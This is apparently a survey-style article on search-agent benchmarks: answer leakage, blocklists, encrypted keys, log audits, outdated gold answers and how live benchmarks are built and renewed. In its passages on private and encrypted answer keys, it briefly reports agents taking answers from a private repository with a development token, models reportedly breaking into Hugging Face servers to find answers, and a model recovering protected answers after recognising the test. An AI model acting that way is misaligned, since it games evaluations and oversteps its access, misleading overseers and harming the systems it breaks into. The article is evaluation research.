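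A high leak rate can also have almost no effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It answered 99% of them correctly with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have helped. A year earlier, Han and colleagues found that agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, but checking for those pages would have missed the exam sites and forums that copy medical questions.

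### What blocking websites misses

The most common defence is a blocklist, which stops an agent from seeing certain pages. Anthropic published the one it used for Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, which blocks any page whose address contains one of 27 patterns. The patterns cover whole websites, such as Hugging Face, Scale AI's site and the study-help service Course Hero, as well as single items, including posts on X and Medium and a thread on the forum Hacker News. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, also includes a blocklist for this benchmark.

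The method's main weakness is that nobody can add a single item, such as a forum thread, to the list before finding out that it contains an answer. Until then, agents can still reach it. A copy at a new address also gets through. Blocking whole websites covers more, but it also removes legitimate evidence. For example, an agent may need Hugging Face to answer a question about an open model.

The filter has to cover search results as well as opened pages, because a snippet can contain the answer. Pang and colleagues therefore check queries, results and page requests. Their rules match benchmark names and known hosts, so they would miss a blog post that discusses one question without naming the benchmark.

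One could instead allow only a few trusted sources, but an agent can still find the answers if the benchmark was built from one of them. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues found leaks in 78% of cases.

### Encrypted and private answer keys

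Benchmark makers can encrypt the answer key so that search engines index only scrambled text, which prevents agents from finding the answers by accident. But other researchers have to decrypt the key to grade their agents, and any of them may post a readable copy. In Pang and colleagues' audit, the BrowseComp records that agents opened had the gold answers in plain text. Gating has the same weakness, and people who repost a dataset may also remove its canary string, as Han and colleagues saw with copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. They warned that more capable agents might get past simple encryption themselves. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had in some cases recognised the test and recovered protected answers.

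A stricter policy is to keep the answers private and have the benchmark's developers mark all submissions. Outsiders then can't check the reference answers for errors or repeat the marking. A private answer key also protects the test only if the agent can't reach it. *SlackBench* (2026), a benchmark about collaborative software projects, gave agents a private GitHub access token during development. The token also opened the repository containing all the questions and reference answers, and in a few runs agents took the answers directly from it. The full set of answers is now available only to researchers who request it. In a more serious case, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers to a cybersecurity benchmark.

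Keeping the answers private isn't enough if the questions are public, because anyone can solve a question and publish the solution. Keeping the questions private too helps, but agents still send parts of them to a search engine with every query, and the company that runs the model receives the full text.

### Checking the logs afterwards

Auditors can look for leaks after the test, when they know which pages the agent saw. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every log and flag suspected leaks. Staff then read the flagged logs and marked confirmed cases as incorrect. The method depends on the quality of the first review. An improved version of that review later found three more cases, which lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

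People can also do the whole review. For *RMA* (2026), a system of agents for research mathematics, human reviewers looked at every outside web address that the agents used on a set of problems with public solutions. This is practical for a small set of problems, but on BrowseComp, an agent that opened 20 pages per question would leave more than 25,000 addresses to review.

Outsiders often can't carry out such an audit, because commercial agents may provide only a final report and a list of sources, which wouldn't show that an answer had appeared in a search snippet. Even with a complete log, an auditor has to decide how to treat an agent that had already found the answer elsewhere, and the score depends on that decision.

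Developers of other kinds of benchmarks can turn off web access. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes programming tests in which agents had no web access, although some tasks linked to useful information there. The researchers also searched the logs for commands that could reveal later versions of the code, and counted any successful run containing one as a failure. Agents in a web search test still need something to search, but its developers can replace the web with a fixed set of documents, as *BrowseComp-Plus* does, and remove any leaked answers from it. Wang and colleagues recommend such closed environments, which make comparisons fairer but can't support questions about events after the documents were collected.

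### Which live designs help

As a next step, Han and colleagues suggest benchmarks whose answers change over time. Live benchmarks handle a copied answer key differently depending on whether their answers keep changing.

New time-bounded questions are safe at first because nobody has published a copy. If the makers test every agent before releasing the questions and keep the key out of the agents' reach, search-time contamination can't affect the comparison. The protection ends when the makers publish the key, or earlier if someone else publishes a log with the answers. The answer to a time-bounded question doesn't change, so a copy from March is just as useful to an agent in December, and anyone testing a new model then needs new questions.

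It is unclear how quickly a new question set leaks. In the medical study, agents reached explicit answers far more often on MedMCQA than on the newer MedXpertQA, which is consistent with copies accumulating over time. But MedMCQA's questions come from real entrance exams, so study sites would have reprinted them even without the benchmark.

If a benchmark recomputes its answers at the time of the test, a copied answer key works only until the facts change. A share price may change by the next trading day, but a company may keep the same chief executive for several years, and during that time the question is as exposed as a static one. Such a benchmark is therefore better protected if it asks about values that change often.

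An outdated answer key can help reveal copying. An agent that repeats an old answer gets the question wrong, so the leak lowers its score. If the benchmark's makers keep dated snapshots of the gold answers, they can count how often a wrong answer matches one that used to be correct. Some matches will come from ordinary web pages that are out of date, but an unusually high number would be a reason to read the logs.

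The gold programs that compute the answers can also leak. A published program doesn't contain the current answer, but it shows which database or web page the makers used. An agent that found the program would still have to fetch today's figure, but it would no longer have to work out where to look, which is most of the search on many questions.

Questions about future events are protected only until the events happen. After that, they are time-bounded questions, and a copy of the answer will stay correct.

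## How correct answers go out of date

An answer key that nobody has leaked can still become wrong as the world changes.

### Four ways a stored answer fails

In the simplest case, the fact changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites SelfAware, a 2023 question set that gives China as the world's most populous country. By 2025 the correct answer was India. SelfAware also drew on older question sets, so some of its answers were already years old when it came out.

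The premise of a question can change too. One question in FreshQA, which Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FreshLLMs*, is how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. He had no spouse when they wrote it, so a correct answer had to point this out. If he marries again, the correct answer will be the length of that marriage.

Some answers are totals that keep growing, such as a film's box-office revenue, so the stored figure becomes too low. Suppose the gold answer is $412 million and the film has since earned another million. An agent that reports the correct figure of $413 million gets no credit, because the marking rule requires numbers to agree to the last significant figure.

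Finally, the page that supported the answer may move, disappear or change, even if the fact stays the same. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) searched the web for several thousand questions, including some from FreshQA and SealQA, and fetched the top pages again at intervals of up to a week. It estimated that half of the pages change within three hours for questions with fast-changing answers, and within 22 days for questions with timeless answers. Any difference in a page's main text counted as a change, so many of these edits probably left the answer intact. The 22-day figure is also an extrapolation, because the pages were followed for only a week.

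*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast correct claims lose their support. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a suitable backpack for under $75. It has no stored answers, so a judge model checks each of the agent's claims against the live web page that the agent cites. When the judge marked the same finished answers again, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. Scores showed no such decline when three agents were run afresh 30 days apart, so the tasks had not become harder. The fall came from both facts that changed, such as prices, and pages that the judge could no longer open.

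### What outdated answers do to a score

An agent that always finds the current fact is marked wrong on every question whose gold answer is out of date, while a model that repeats what was true when the benchmark came out can score 100%. This can reverse a ranking. If 24% of the gold answers are out of date, an agent that finds the current fact nine times out of ten scores about 68% and ranks below a model that recalls 70% of the old answers.

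Jiang and colleagues estimated d for five widely used benchmarks in July 2025. They selected the questions whose answers can change, had a language model extract the current answer from search results, and compared it with the gold answer. They also tested eight fairly small models without search and counted how often a model's answer matched the current answer but not the gold one.

| Benchmark | Released | Gold answers out of date | Current answers marked wrong, range over eight models |
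|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.1% | 9.2–19.9% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 63.8% | 7.6–17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24.2% | 9.5–24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.9% | 8.1–23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.3% | 10.5–22.5% |

The percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. Some are probably too high. Human checkers found that about 90% of a sample of extracted answers reflected the search results, and errors in the rest could make a correct gold answer look outdated. BoolQ's questions are yes-or-no, and it is hard to believe that almost two-thirds of the time-sensitive answers flipped in six years, especially when the older TriviaQA has a much lower rate.

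The highest figure in the last column, for GPT-4o-mini, is doubtful for another reason. The model appeared to give the current answer to nearly every outdated question in Natural Questions, although it could not search. It had also extracted many of the "current" answers, so the figure may be high because the model's answers were compared with its own earlier output.

Even so, the study has good evidence that a benchmark can reward outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the gold answers. With the passages, they matched the gold answers 12.2 points more often than current facts. The old passages had led the model to give outdated answers, which the benchmark counted as correct.

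### FreshQA and revision by hand

FreshQA was the first well-known attempt to keep a set of questions and revise the answers. Vu and colleagues released it in October 2023 with 600 questions, 150 of each of four types:

- Never-changing questions have answers that almost never change, such as the breed of dog that Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- Slow-changing questions have answers that typically change over several years, such as which team made the largest comeback in an NFL game.
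- Fast-changing questions have answers that typically change within a year, such as the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres, a German board game award.
- False-premise questions contain a mistake that the model has to point out. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

A question's type can change. The question about Musk's marriage would move from false-premise to fast-changing if he married again. For each question, the writers recorded a supporting web page, the year in which the answer last changed, and the date of the next expected review. Relaxed marking considers only the main answer, while strict marking gives no credit if any claim in the response is false or out of date.

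Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. A simple estimate shows why manual revision needs such a limit. If changes come at random times and a reviewer corrects the answer at every check, the share of time for which it is wrong is

share of time out of date = 1 − (1 − e^(−x)) / x

where x is the average number of changes between two checks. An answer that changes once a year is out of date about 1% of the time with weekly checks and 4% with monthly ones. If it changes once a week, weekly checks still leave it wrong 37% of the time.

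FreshQA's makers have kept revising it, though with interruptions. On the project's GitHub page, FreshLLMs, they promise an update "weekly or upon request" and link to older versions by date. They released new versions almost every week from late February to October 2024. A later copy of the page in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms lists versions up to 6 May 2025, but none between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. If fast-changing answers change once a year on average, about 12% of them would have been wrong by the end of that 47-day gap. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, used a version dated 21 April 2026, so revision continued for at least two and a half years, though it is unclear whether updates are still weekly.

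Revision helps only if researchers use the latest version, and even then errors can remain. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 144 questions about changing facts from FreshQA, SealQA and a third benchmark. None of their FreshQA answers was dated later than 2025, which suggests they used an older version. When they reviewed failed answers, they found that some of the gold answers were at fault. In 76% of these cases the correct answer had changed, and in another 10% the source page no longer supported the gold answer. Reviewing only failed answers can't reveal cases in which an agent repeats a stale gold answer and gets credit for it.

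### SealQA and conflicting search results

Old facts also remain on the web alongside new ones. FreshQA questions are often simple enough for the top search results to answer directly. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses questions whose search results either conflict, with some pages right and others wrong, or don't contain the answer at all. Six researchers worked on the benchmark for eight months, and each question took more than an hour.

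The main set, Seal-0, has 111 questions. The researchers kept a question only if several models, including GPT-4.1, failed it in all of 10 to 15 attempts, with and without search. SealQA-Hard adds other difficult questions, for a total of 254. The answer never changes for 31.1% of these questions, changes slowly for 43.7% and changes fast for 25.2%. In a third version, LongSeal, the model receives one helpful document among many misleading ones instead of searching.

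Search can lower scores on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% of SealQA-Hard correctly from memory but only 11.0% when the researchers put Google results into its prompt. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, and rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on those whose answers change quickly. The model could often recall the stable facts without search, and the search results led it to wrong answers. Models trained to use a search tool did better. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 63.8% with search, although the researchers tested it after the benchmark's release and could not rule out contamination.

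People found the questions hard too. Five researchers who had not helped write them averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. When they received five pages per question, including one with the right answer, their average rose only to 50.4%.

Pham and colleagues also promised regular revisions, and there is some evidence that they made them. In the version that Hu, Singh and colleagues used, 21 of the 64 fast-changing questions have answers that date from 2026, after the original release.

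### Answering changing questions without search

The table breaks down by model the closed-book results that Zhang and colleagues reported in February 2026.

| Model | FreshQA, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | SealQA-Hard, all | SealQA-Hard, fast-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 46.8% | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 47.4% | 31.9% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 23.2% | 20.3% |
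| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 34.4% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 40.9% | 31.5% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no thinking | 55.3% | 35.7% | 27.6% | 20.3% |

Vu and colleagues built FreshQA to test whether models state facts correctly, with or without search, so its overall scores don't show that the benchmark failed. They made a quarter of the questions never-changing and another quarter false-premise, and a model can answer many of these from memory. The questions outside the fast-changing group make up three-quarters of the benchmark, and by calculation Gemini 3 Pro got about 84% of them right.

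Scores on fast-changing questions are a better test of Zhang and colleagues' objection that models can answer such questions offline. One reason they can is that "fast-changing" means the answer changes within about a year. If an answer changes once a year on average and a model's knowledge is six months old, the answer has a 61% chance of still being the same. Other answers change and then return to an earlier value. Vu and colleagues mention the television series *Succession*, which won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote their paper. A model trained in 2021 could therefore name the right series without knowing about the later award. Models can also guess, for example by naming the favourite to win a competition.

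The exact scores depend on how researchers run the test. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 got only 1.6% of the fast-changing SealQA-Hard questions right without search, or one of 64. Zhang and colleagues reported 21.9%, or 14 questions. The gap is more likely to come from differences in the prompt or the marking than from newer gold answers, though neither paper settles the matter. Zhang and colleagues may have used newer answers, but those should have made the test harder for an old model. With so few questions, chance alone could also move Gemini 3 Pro's 31.2% by about 11 points in either direction.

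In a test by Hu, Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 correctly answered 69.4% of 49 fast-changing FreshQA questions without search. The prompt told the model which year the answer should describe, which in effect limited questions with changing answers to a set period. That year was 2024 or earlier for 16 questions and 2025 for the other 33. GPT-5.4's training data run to the end of August 2025, so the model could have learned many of the answers in training. On the SealQA-Hard questions, GPT-5.4 scored 29.7%.

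### Excluding changing answers or testing them

The easier way to handle facts that may change is to leave them out of a live benchmark. *LiveBrowseComp* excludes growing totals, live standings and chart rankings if they may change within its 90-day window, and Zhang and colleagues likewise reject answers that may change. Researchers can then mark every agent against the same answer key, and others can check the marking later.

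Using only questions with stable answers depends on predicting which answers will stay the same. A sports record may look permanent and still be broken, and a 90-day filter does not protect against an answer that changes in the sixth month. This restriction also removes many of the questions that require an agent to tell a current page from one that used to be correct. People who ask for a price or the name of an office-holder usually need an agent that can make this distinction.

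Alternatively, a benchmark can test whether an agent keeps up with changing answers. Wang and colleagues argue for this in finance, where an agent is useful only if it can distinguish the current value from older ones and from figures that use different reporting periods or definitions. An agent that repeats last week's figure should fail. But the gold answer must then be current whenever the question is asked, and manual revision is too slow for share prices. FreshQA and SealQA both exclude answers that change too often, and a benchmark that includes them needs gold programs.

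A designer can also write a date into the question. The question "Which game was the latest winner of the Spiel des Jahres on 1 September 2026?" has a fixed answer, but an agent still has to choose between the winners of several years. But the agent no longer has to work out what "latest" means today, and later models may know the answer from training.

A benchmark can use more than one of these designs. Zhang and colleagues, for example, are working on an extension with questions whose answers may change as events unfold.

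## Replacing old questions with new ones

Some benchmark makers retire their questions and write new ones about recent events. Zhou and colleagues instead keep each question and run code to fetch its current answer. Makers who replace their questions have to repeat the work for every release, so the effort each question takes matters more than it does for a fixed benchmark.

### From news quizzes to automatic construction

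*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) uses questions written by journalists. Every Saturday from June 2022, the researchers posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and other groups could submit answers until the next set appeared. To collect the questions, the researchers only had to run an extraction script and check its output.

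This was cheap, but the researchers could only use the questions the quizzes offered. About 12% didn't need recent information. One mentioned that Microsoft had just retired Internet Explorer and asked what year it first appeared. Most questions were also easy for anyone with a search engine, and the researchers got 96.7% of a sample of 300 right. The multiple-choice format also made guessing possible. Without searching, GPT-3 chose the right option 44.9% of the time, but when it had to write the answer, it matched the gold answer exactly only 15.3% of the time.

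The series depended on people to continue it. *NeoQA* (2025) reports that the dataset ends on 12 January 2024. Journalists kept writing the quizzes after that, and the *NeoQA* researchers collected another 660 questions from archived copies, up to September 2024. *OKBench* (2025), which describes a fully automated benchmark that researchers can generate on demand, lists the series' reliance on outside quizzes and a weekly schedule as a limitation.

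In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) test general skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning with questions that they regularly replace. Each month they replace about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole set changes in about six months. They also keep new questions private for a month, so a sixth of the current test is unpublished. Gradual replacement limits the work because they have to run at most 50 models on about 200 questions a month. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, still describes monthly updates to LiveBench and lists 21 datasets in seven categories, up from the original 18 tasks in six.

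LiveBench doesn't test web search, and many of its questions use new text but don't require new knowledge. In one task, a program adds typing errors to the abstract of a recent scientific paper, and the model has to correct them. This works as long as the model hasn't seen the abstract, whereas a search benchmark needs questions whose answers the model hasn't learned.

In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu and colleagues automated the search for such answers using Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as subject, relation and object, such as "Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Inter Miami". Many entries have start and end dates. A program sorts the entries for each subject and relation by start date and picks those where the object changed after a model's training cutoff. It skips cases where the old object has returned, such as a player rejoining his former club.

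The program then searches the revision history of the relevant Wikipedia article for a version that was saved after the change and has a summary naming both the subject and the object. A template turns the fact into a question. Linking facts produces harder questions, such as who coaches the team that Messi plays for. Human checkers found 96.7% of the single-fact answers and 97.3% of the linked ones correct. To renew the benchmark, a researcher downloads the latest copy of Wikidata and runs the program again. But *AntiLeakBench* tests reading rather than searching, since the prompt includes the article.

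### Questions from clusters of news articles

For LiveNewsBench, Zhang and colleagues begin with Wikipedia's archive of current events, which has short summaries of major news from around the world. GPT-4.1 turns each summary into a search query. A search engine then looks for articles that about 100 selected news outlets published between three days before the event and 11 days after it. The researchers add the articles that Wikipedia cites and download archived copies, so that later edits can't change their sources. GPT-4.1 removes articles about other events, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event.

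GPT-5.1 reads each cluster of articles, drafts several question-answer pairs and selects the best one. It can skip a cluster that has too little material. The question should combine information from several articles, and the model has to quote the sentences it used. Its instructions include examples of bad questions. One asks how much of Chelsea's prize money at the 2025 Club World Cup came from the rounds before the final, but it gives both the total and the amount for the final, so an agent only needs to subtract. Another refers to "the CNN article", which an agent may never find.

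GPT-5.1 then checks each question-answer pair in two ways. First, it answers the question again from the articles, and the pair is kept only if the two answers agree. Second, it compares the pair with a reworded version of the instructions. Because the same model writes and checks the questions, a misreading it makes consistently will pass. The researchers accepted this risk because other models often failed to work out the right answers, and using them as checkers would have removed hard questions along with faulty ones.

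The recency rule is also weaker than the benchmark's purpose requires. The instructions exclude questions answerable with knowledge from before early 2025, but the test questions concern events in November and December of that year. The rule would allow a question that a model could answer from an article published in summer 2025.

One of the researchers then reviewed the surviving pairs until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15% of those reviewed. An outside researcher who reviewed 100 pairs rejected 19% and agreed with the first reviewer on 92%. A pair could be rejected because its answer was wrong or because its question was ambiguous or too easy.

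Zhang and colleagues argue that the questions without human review are nearly as good as the reviewed ones, but their comparison is weak evidence for this. Six models had similar scores, and ranked in the same order, on the 200 reviewed questions and on the full test set of 340. The full set includes the reviewed questions, so the two scores were bound to be close. If the models gave the same answers in both comparisons, Gemini 3 Pro got about 73% of the other 140 questions right, against 60.5% of the reviewed ones, and GPT-4.1 got about 64%, against 72.5%. Gemini would then rise from fourth place to second on those 140 questions alone. Chance may explain much of these differences, because the set is so small.

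The first release has more than 1,100 questions and cost an estimated $700 to build, or about 63 cents per question. That figure probably leaves out the researchers' time. The researchers plan to renew the benchmark every quarter, and to continue the human review for at least two years if there is enough interest. Each release divides the questions by the date of the event they ask about. Questions about the latest two months form the test set, and those about the month before form a validation set. Older questions, including former test questions, go into a public training set for developers of search agents.

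### Obscure facts and human writers

*LiveBrowseComp* looks for recent facts that few people have written about and avoids major news events. It draws these facts from six databases of dated records covering world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. A first filter drops any event whose main facts were available more than 90 days earlier.

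A second filter scores how obscure each event is, and it kept about 1,000 of 459,000 news articles. A language model rated each article by the size of its audience, the fame of the people in it and its effect on society. The researchers kept a middle band of ratings, which excluded the articles below it, mostly spam, and the global headlines above it. The film filter favours titles with few votes and no box-office revenue, but it also requires a description and at least three cast members, so that an agent has something to find.

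For some of the databases, prominent events score higher instead. The sports filter gives points for finals and for crowds above 50,000, and the earthquake filter gives the most points to magnitudes of 7 or more. Some well-known events could therefore have passed, although a writer can still ask about an obscure detail of one. A third filter removes facts that may change.

Human annotators write the questions, and each had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions to qualify. An annotator receives one of the selected records and does further research. One record was for *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. The question describes the film's two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every budget starts from zero. It adds that the film is about diaspora and the search for home, and that the director also plays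 the lead, then asks for the title. A question's answer must not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's text.

Each question then goes through three checks:

- **Correctness:** Three reviewers open every page that supports the answer. They also examine any other answers that language models have proposed.
- **Difficulty:** Three people who have not seen the answer try to find it. If any of them succeeds within 30 minutes, the question is out.
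- **Recency:** Three reviewers look for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they can replace all of them, the question doesn't depend on new information and is also out.

A fourth person compares the three results of each check and settles disagreements. The current version has 335 questions.

These rules require only one recent clue, and the answer can be old. One published example begins with a software vulnerability that became public in 2026, but the answer is the year of an earlier vulnerability in an email-marketing tool. A model could guess that year, 2020, without finding the recent clue. Correct guesses seem rare, since every model scored below 2% without search.

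Reviewing questions takes a lot of time. In the difficulty check, nobody solved any of the 335 questions within 30 minutes. If the three people kept trying for that long on each question, the check took about 500 hours. At the annotators' pay of about $9.60 an hour, that would cost about $4,800, not counting the questions that failed. Writing the questions and doing the other two checks add to this. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that the process is expensive and hard to scale, and sets no date for the next version.

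### Agents that write and check each other's questions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, try to produce questions of similar difficulty without human writers. They use three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The process starts with a model searching the web to compile a list of about 50,000 people, organisations, products and other entities that appeared or changed in 2026.

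The first agent takes one of these names, searches the web and gathers a list of facts. It counts a fact as fresh if it dates from 1 January 2026 or later. At least half of the facts should be fresh, and the answer must be fresh. The agent then writes a question and replaces names and dates with vaguer descriptions.

The second agent checks each fresh fact by looking for at least two independent sources besides the original page. It also judges from memory whether the older facts are so well known that a model could identify the subject immediately. It discards unreliable fresh facts and famous old ones. If fewer than five facts remain, the first agent has to search again.

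The third agent turns the question into a reasoning graph, a diagram of the steps from the clues to the answer. Each point in the graph is a set of people, things or values, and three operations connect these sets. Projection follows a relation, for example from the Turing Award to its winners. Intersection keeps what two sets have in common, such as winners who are women. Complement keeps everything outside a set, such as people who have never won.

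A program can then search the graph for faults. Suppose a question describes a museum through its architect and asks who became the museum's director in February 2026. The agent is meant to go from the architect to the museum and then to the director. If the question also mentions a gallery that the new director used to run, an agent can go directly from the gallery to the director and never identify the museum. This shortcut appears in the graph as a second path to the answer. The program can also find useless clues, such as a remark about a football club unconnected to the rest of the question. The third agent tells the first what to repair and suggests a way to make the question harder. They repeat this for at least five rounds, until the graph has at least five connections and none of these faults.

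After a check of the wording, six models attempt each question three times. Wang and colleagues discard questions that all six can solve. They also discard a question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts (at least 15) give the same wrong answer, because that answer may also be valid. On a hard question, many attempts fail in different ways, so a question with two valid answers can easily pass this check. The manual check in *LiveBrowseComp* is stricter.

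The result is 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. Two experts from the research team examined half of them:

| What the experts checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| All the supporting facts are correct | 94.2% |
| The question is unambiguous and fits the supporting facts | 90.8% |
| The answer follows from the supporting facts | 100.0% |
| All three | 87.8% |

If the other half is similar, about 98 of the 800 questions have a fault. The true number may be higher, because the experts worked from the stored facts instead of researching each question themselves, so they had little chance of noticing a second valid answer. Six other people tried to answer questions with a web browser, but they solved only 22% within two hours each. For most of the questions they tried, nobody has confirmed the gold answer by finding it independently.

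Generating the questions without human writers still took about 40,000 hours of GPU time, or 50 hours for each published question, as well as 57,000 searches and 64,000 page visits. Assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the GPU time alone would cost $80,000, or $100 per question. Wang and colleagues promise continuous renewal at minimal cost in the paper's introduction, but they later settle on one update a year because generating questions is expensive and fresh facts are scarce.

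Each annual update will begin with a closed-book test. The researchers will give every old question to the best models of the time, without search tools, and remove the questions that most of the models answer correctly. They will then set a later cutoff date for fresh facts and generate new questions. A question whose answer only one or two models have learned would stay in the benchmark and continue to favour those models. The test also can't detect copies of the answers on the web, and the dataset is already on Hugging Face.

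Answers can also go out of date within a year. The filters that Wang and colleagues describe don't check whether an answer will stay true, even though the starting names include people newly appointed to a post, who may leave it before the next update.

### Certifying a unique answer with a database

None of these methods can prove that a question has only one answer on the open web. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) offers a narrower guarantee by working inside Wikidata. Its program compares two snapshots of the database and lists the facts that are new or different in the later one. It removes entries about formatting, names that could refer to several things, and statements that Wikidata's editors have marked as obsolete. It then builds questions at three levels:

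- **Level 1** asks for a single fact, such as the country in which the 2026 ICLR conference will take place.
- **Level 2** adds conditions until only one entity fits. An example is the footballer who has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr.
- **Level 3** makes a condition vaguer, for example by replacing Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another step.

For every question, the program sends Wikidata a query that counts the matching answers, and it accepts the question only if the count is one. This check is fast and covers the whole database, but it can't account for facts the database is missing. If a second footballer has played for the same three clubs but Wikidata leaves one of those clubs out of his record, the count will still be one.

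A newly added Wikidata fact may also be decades old, because volunteers often add historical facts. The program treats a newly added fact from the 1950s like one from last week. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the start dates in the database. The footballer in the level 2 example is Cristiano Ronaldo, who joined Al Nassr around the beginning of 2023, so a model trained after that could know the answer.

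The researchers built two batches of 300 questions, one from changes between September and December 2021 and the other from changes between May and August 2025. Five PhD researchers reviewed all 600. The main tests used four small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy without search, with up to three retrieved passages in the prompt, and with Search-R1, a method that trains a model to write its own search queries. Each figure is the average of the three levels.

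| Model | 2021, no search | 2021, passages | 2021, Search-R1 | 2025, no search | 2025, passages | 2025, Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0% | 26.7% | 44.9% | 3.3% | 13.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 2.8% | 16.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0% | 40.3% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | 52.8% | 54.8% | 7.0% | 26.6% | 28.4% |

Every model did much worse on the 2025 questions. *LiveSearchBench* reports that retrieval also helped more on these questions, but this is true only in relative terms. Search-R1 multiplied the 14-billion-parameter model's no-search accuracy by about four on the 2025 questions and by 2.6 on the 2021 questions. In absolute terms, it added 21.4 percentage points in 2025 and 33.9 in 2021, and the other three models also gained fewer points from it in 2025.

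The formula score = m + (1 − m)s helps separate the causes of the drop, where m is the share of questions the model remembered and s is the share of the rest that it answered by searching. For the largest model, s fell from about 43% to 23%. If s had stayed at 43%, the loss of remembered answers alone would have lowered the score from 54.8% to about 47%. The rest of the drop, about 18 points, came from less successful searching. Memory may also have helped the model search in 2021 by suggesting what to look for, and the researchers note that the 2025 questions may have been harder.

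The scores by level suggest that the newer facts were hard to find. In 2021, the same model with Search-R1 scored 73.3% on level 1 and 61.0% on level 2. In 2025 the order reversed, with 29.3% on level 1 and 38.0% on level 2. According to the researchers, this is because level 1 questions often concern rare or new entities that search engines have little information about, while the extra conditions at level 2 give the model more to search for. A low score on recent questions can therefore reflect the search engine's coverage as well as the agent's skill.

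### Comparing cost, labour and errors

| Benchmark | Questions per release | Renewal | Reported cost | Human work | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealTimeQA | About 30 | Weekly, until January 2024 | None given | Journalists write, researchers extract | None given |
| AntiLeakBench | Varies | With any new copy of Wikidata | None given | Quality check only | About 3% of answers wrong |
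| LiveNewsBench | More than 1,100, of which 340 for testing | Quarterly | $700 | Review of 200 test questions | 15–19% rejected in review |
| LiveBrowseComp | 335 | No fixed date | Pay of $9.60 an hour | Writing and three checks | None given |
| EvoBrowseComp | 800 | Yearly | 40,000 GPU hours | Quality check of 400 questions | 12.2% of the sample |
| LiveSearchBench | 300 | No fixed date | None given | Review by five researchers | None given |

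The figures in the last column come from different checks, so they do not rank the benchmarks by quality. Wu and colleagues checked whether answers about one or a few linked facts were correct. The LiveNewsBench reviewers also rejected questions that broke the writing rules, and they removed the faulty questions from the 200-question set. One system matched 90% of the remaining gold answers, so few of them can be wrong. But the 12.2% for EvoBrowseComp comes from a sample of its published questions.

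It is probably most practical to have a model write the questions and a person accept or reject them. At a rejection rate of 15%, a reviewer must check about 235 questions to get 200, which one person can do every quarter. However, these questions are easier than those in LiveBrowseComp or EvoBrowseComp, and a benchmark of easy questions stops distinguishing between agents as they improve.

Faster renewal leaves no time for human review. *NEEDLE*, a benchmark from August 2026 by Gusev, Petri and Styskin, generates new queries about breaking news every hour from news feeds and Google Trends. Its queries about companies, scientific papers, US legal documents and rare names change hourly or daily. NEEDLE tests search services rather than agents. A judge scores the pages each service returns, and the benchmark compares them with the best possible list drawn from all the services' results. A relevant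 page that every service misses therefore doesn't lower any service's score.

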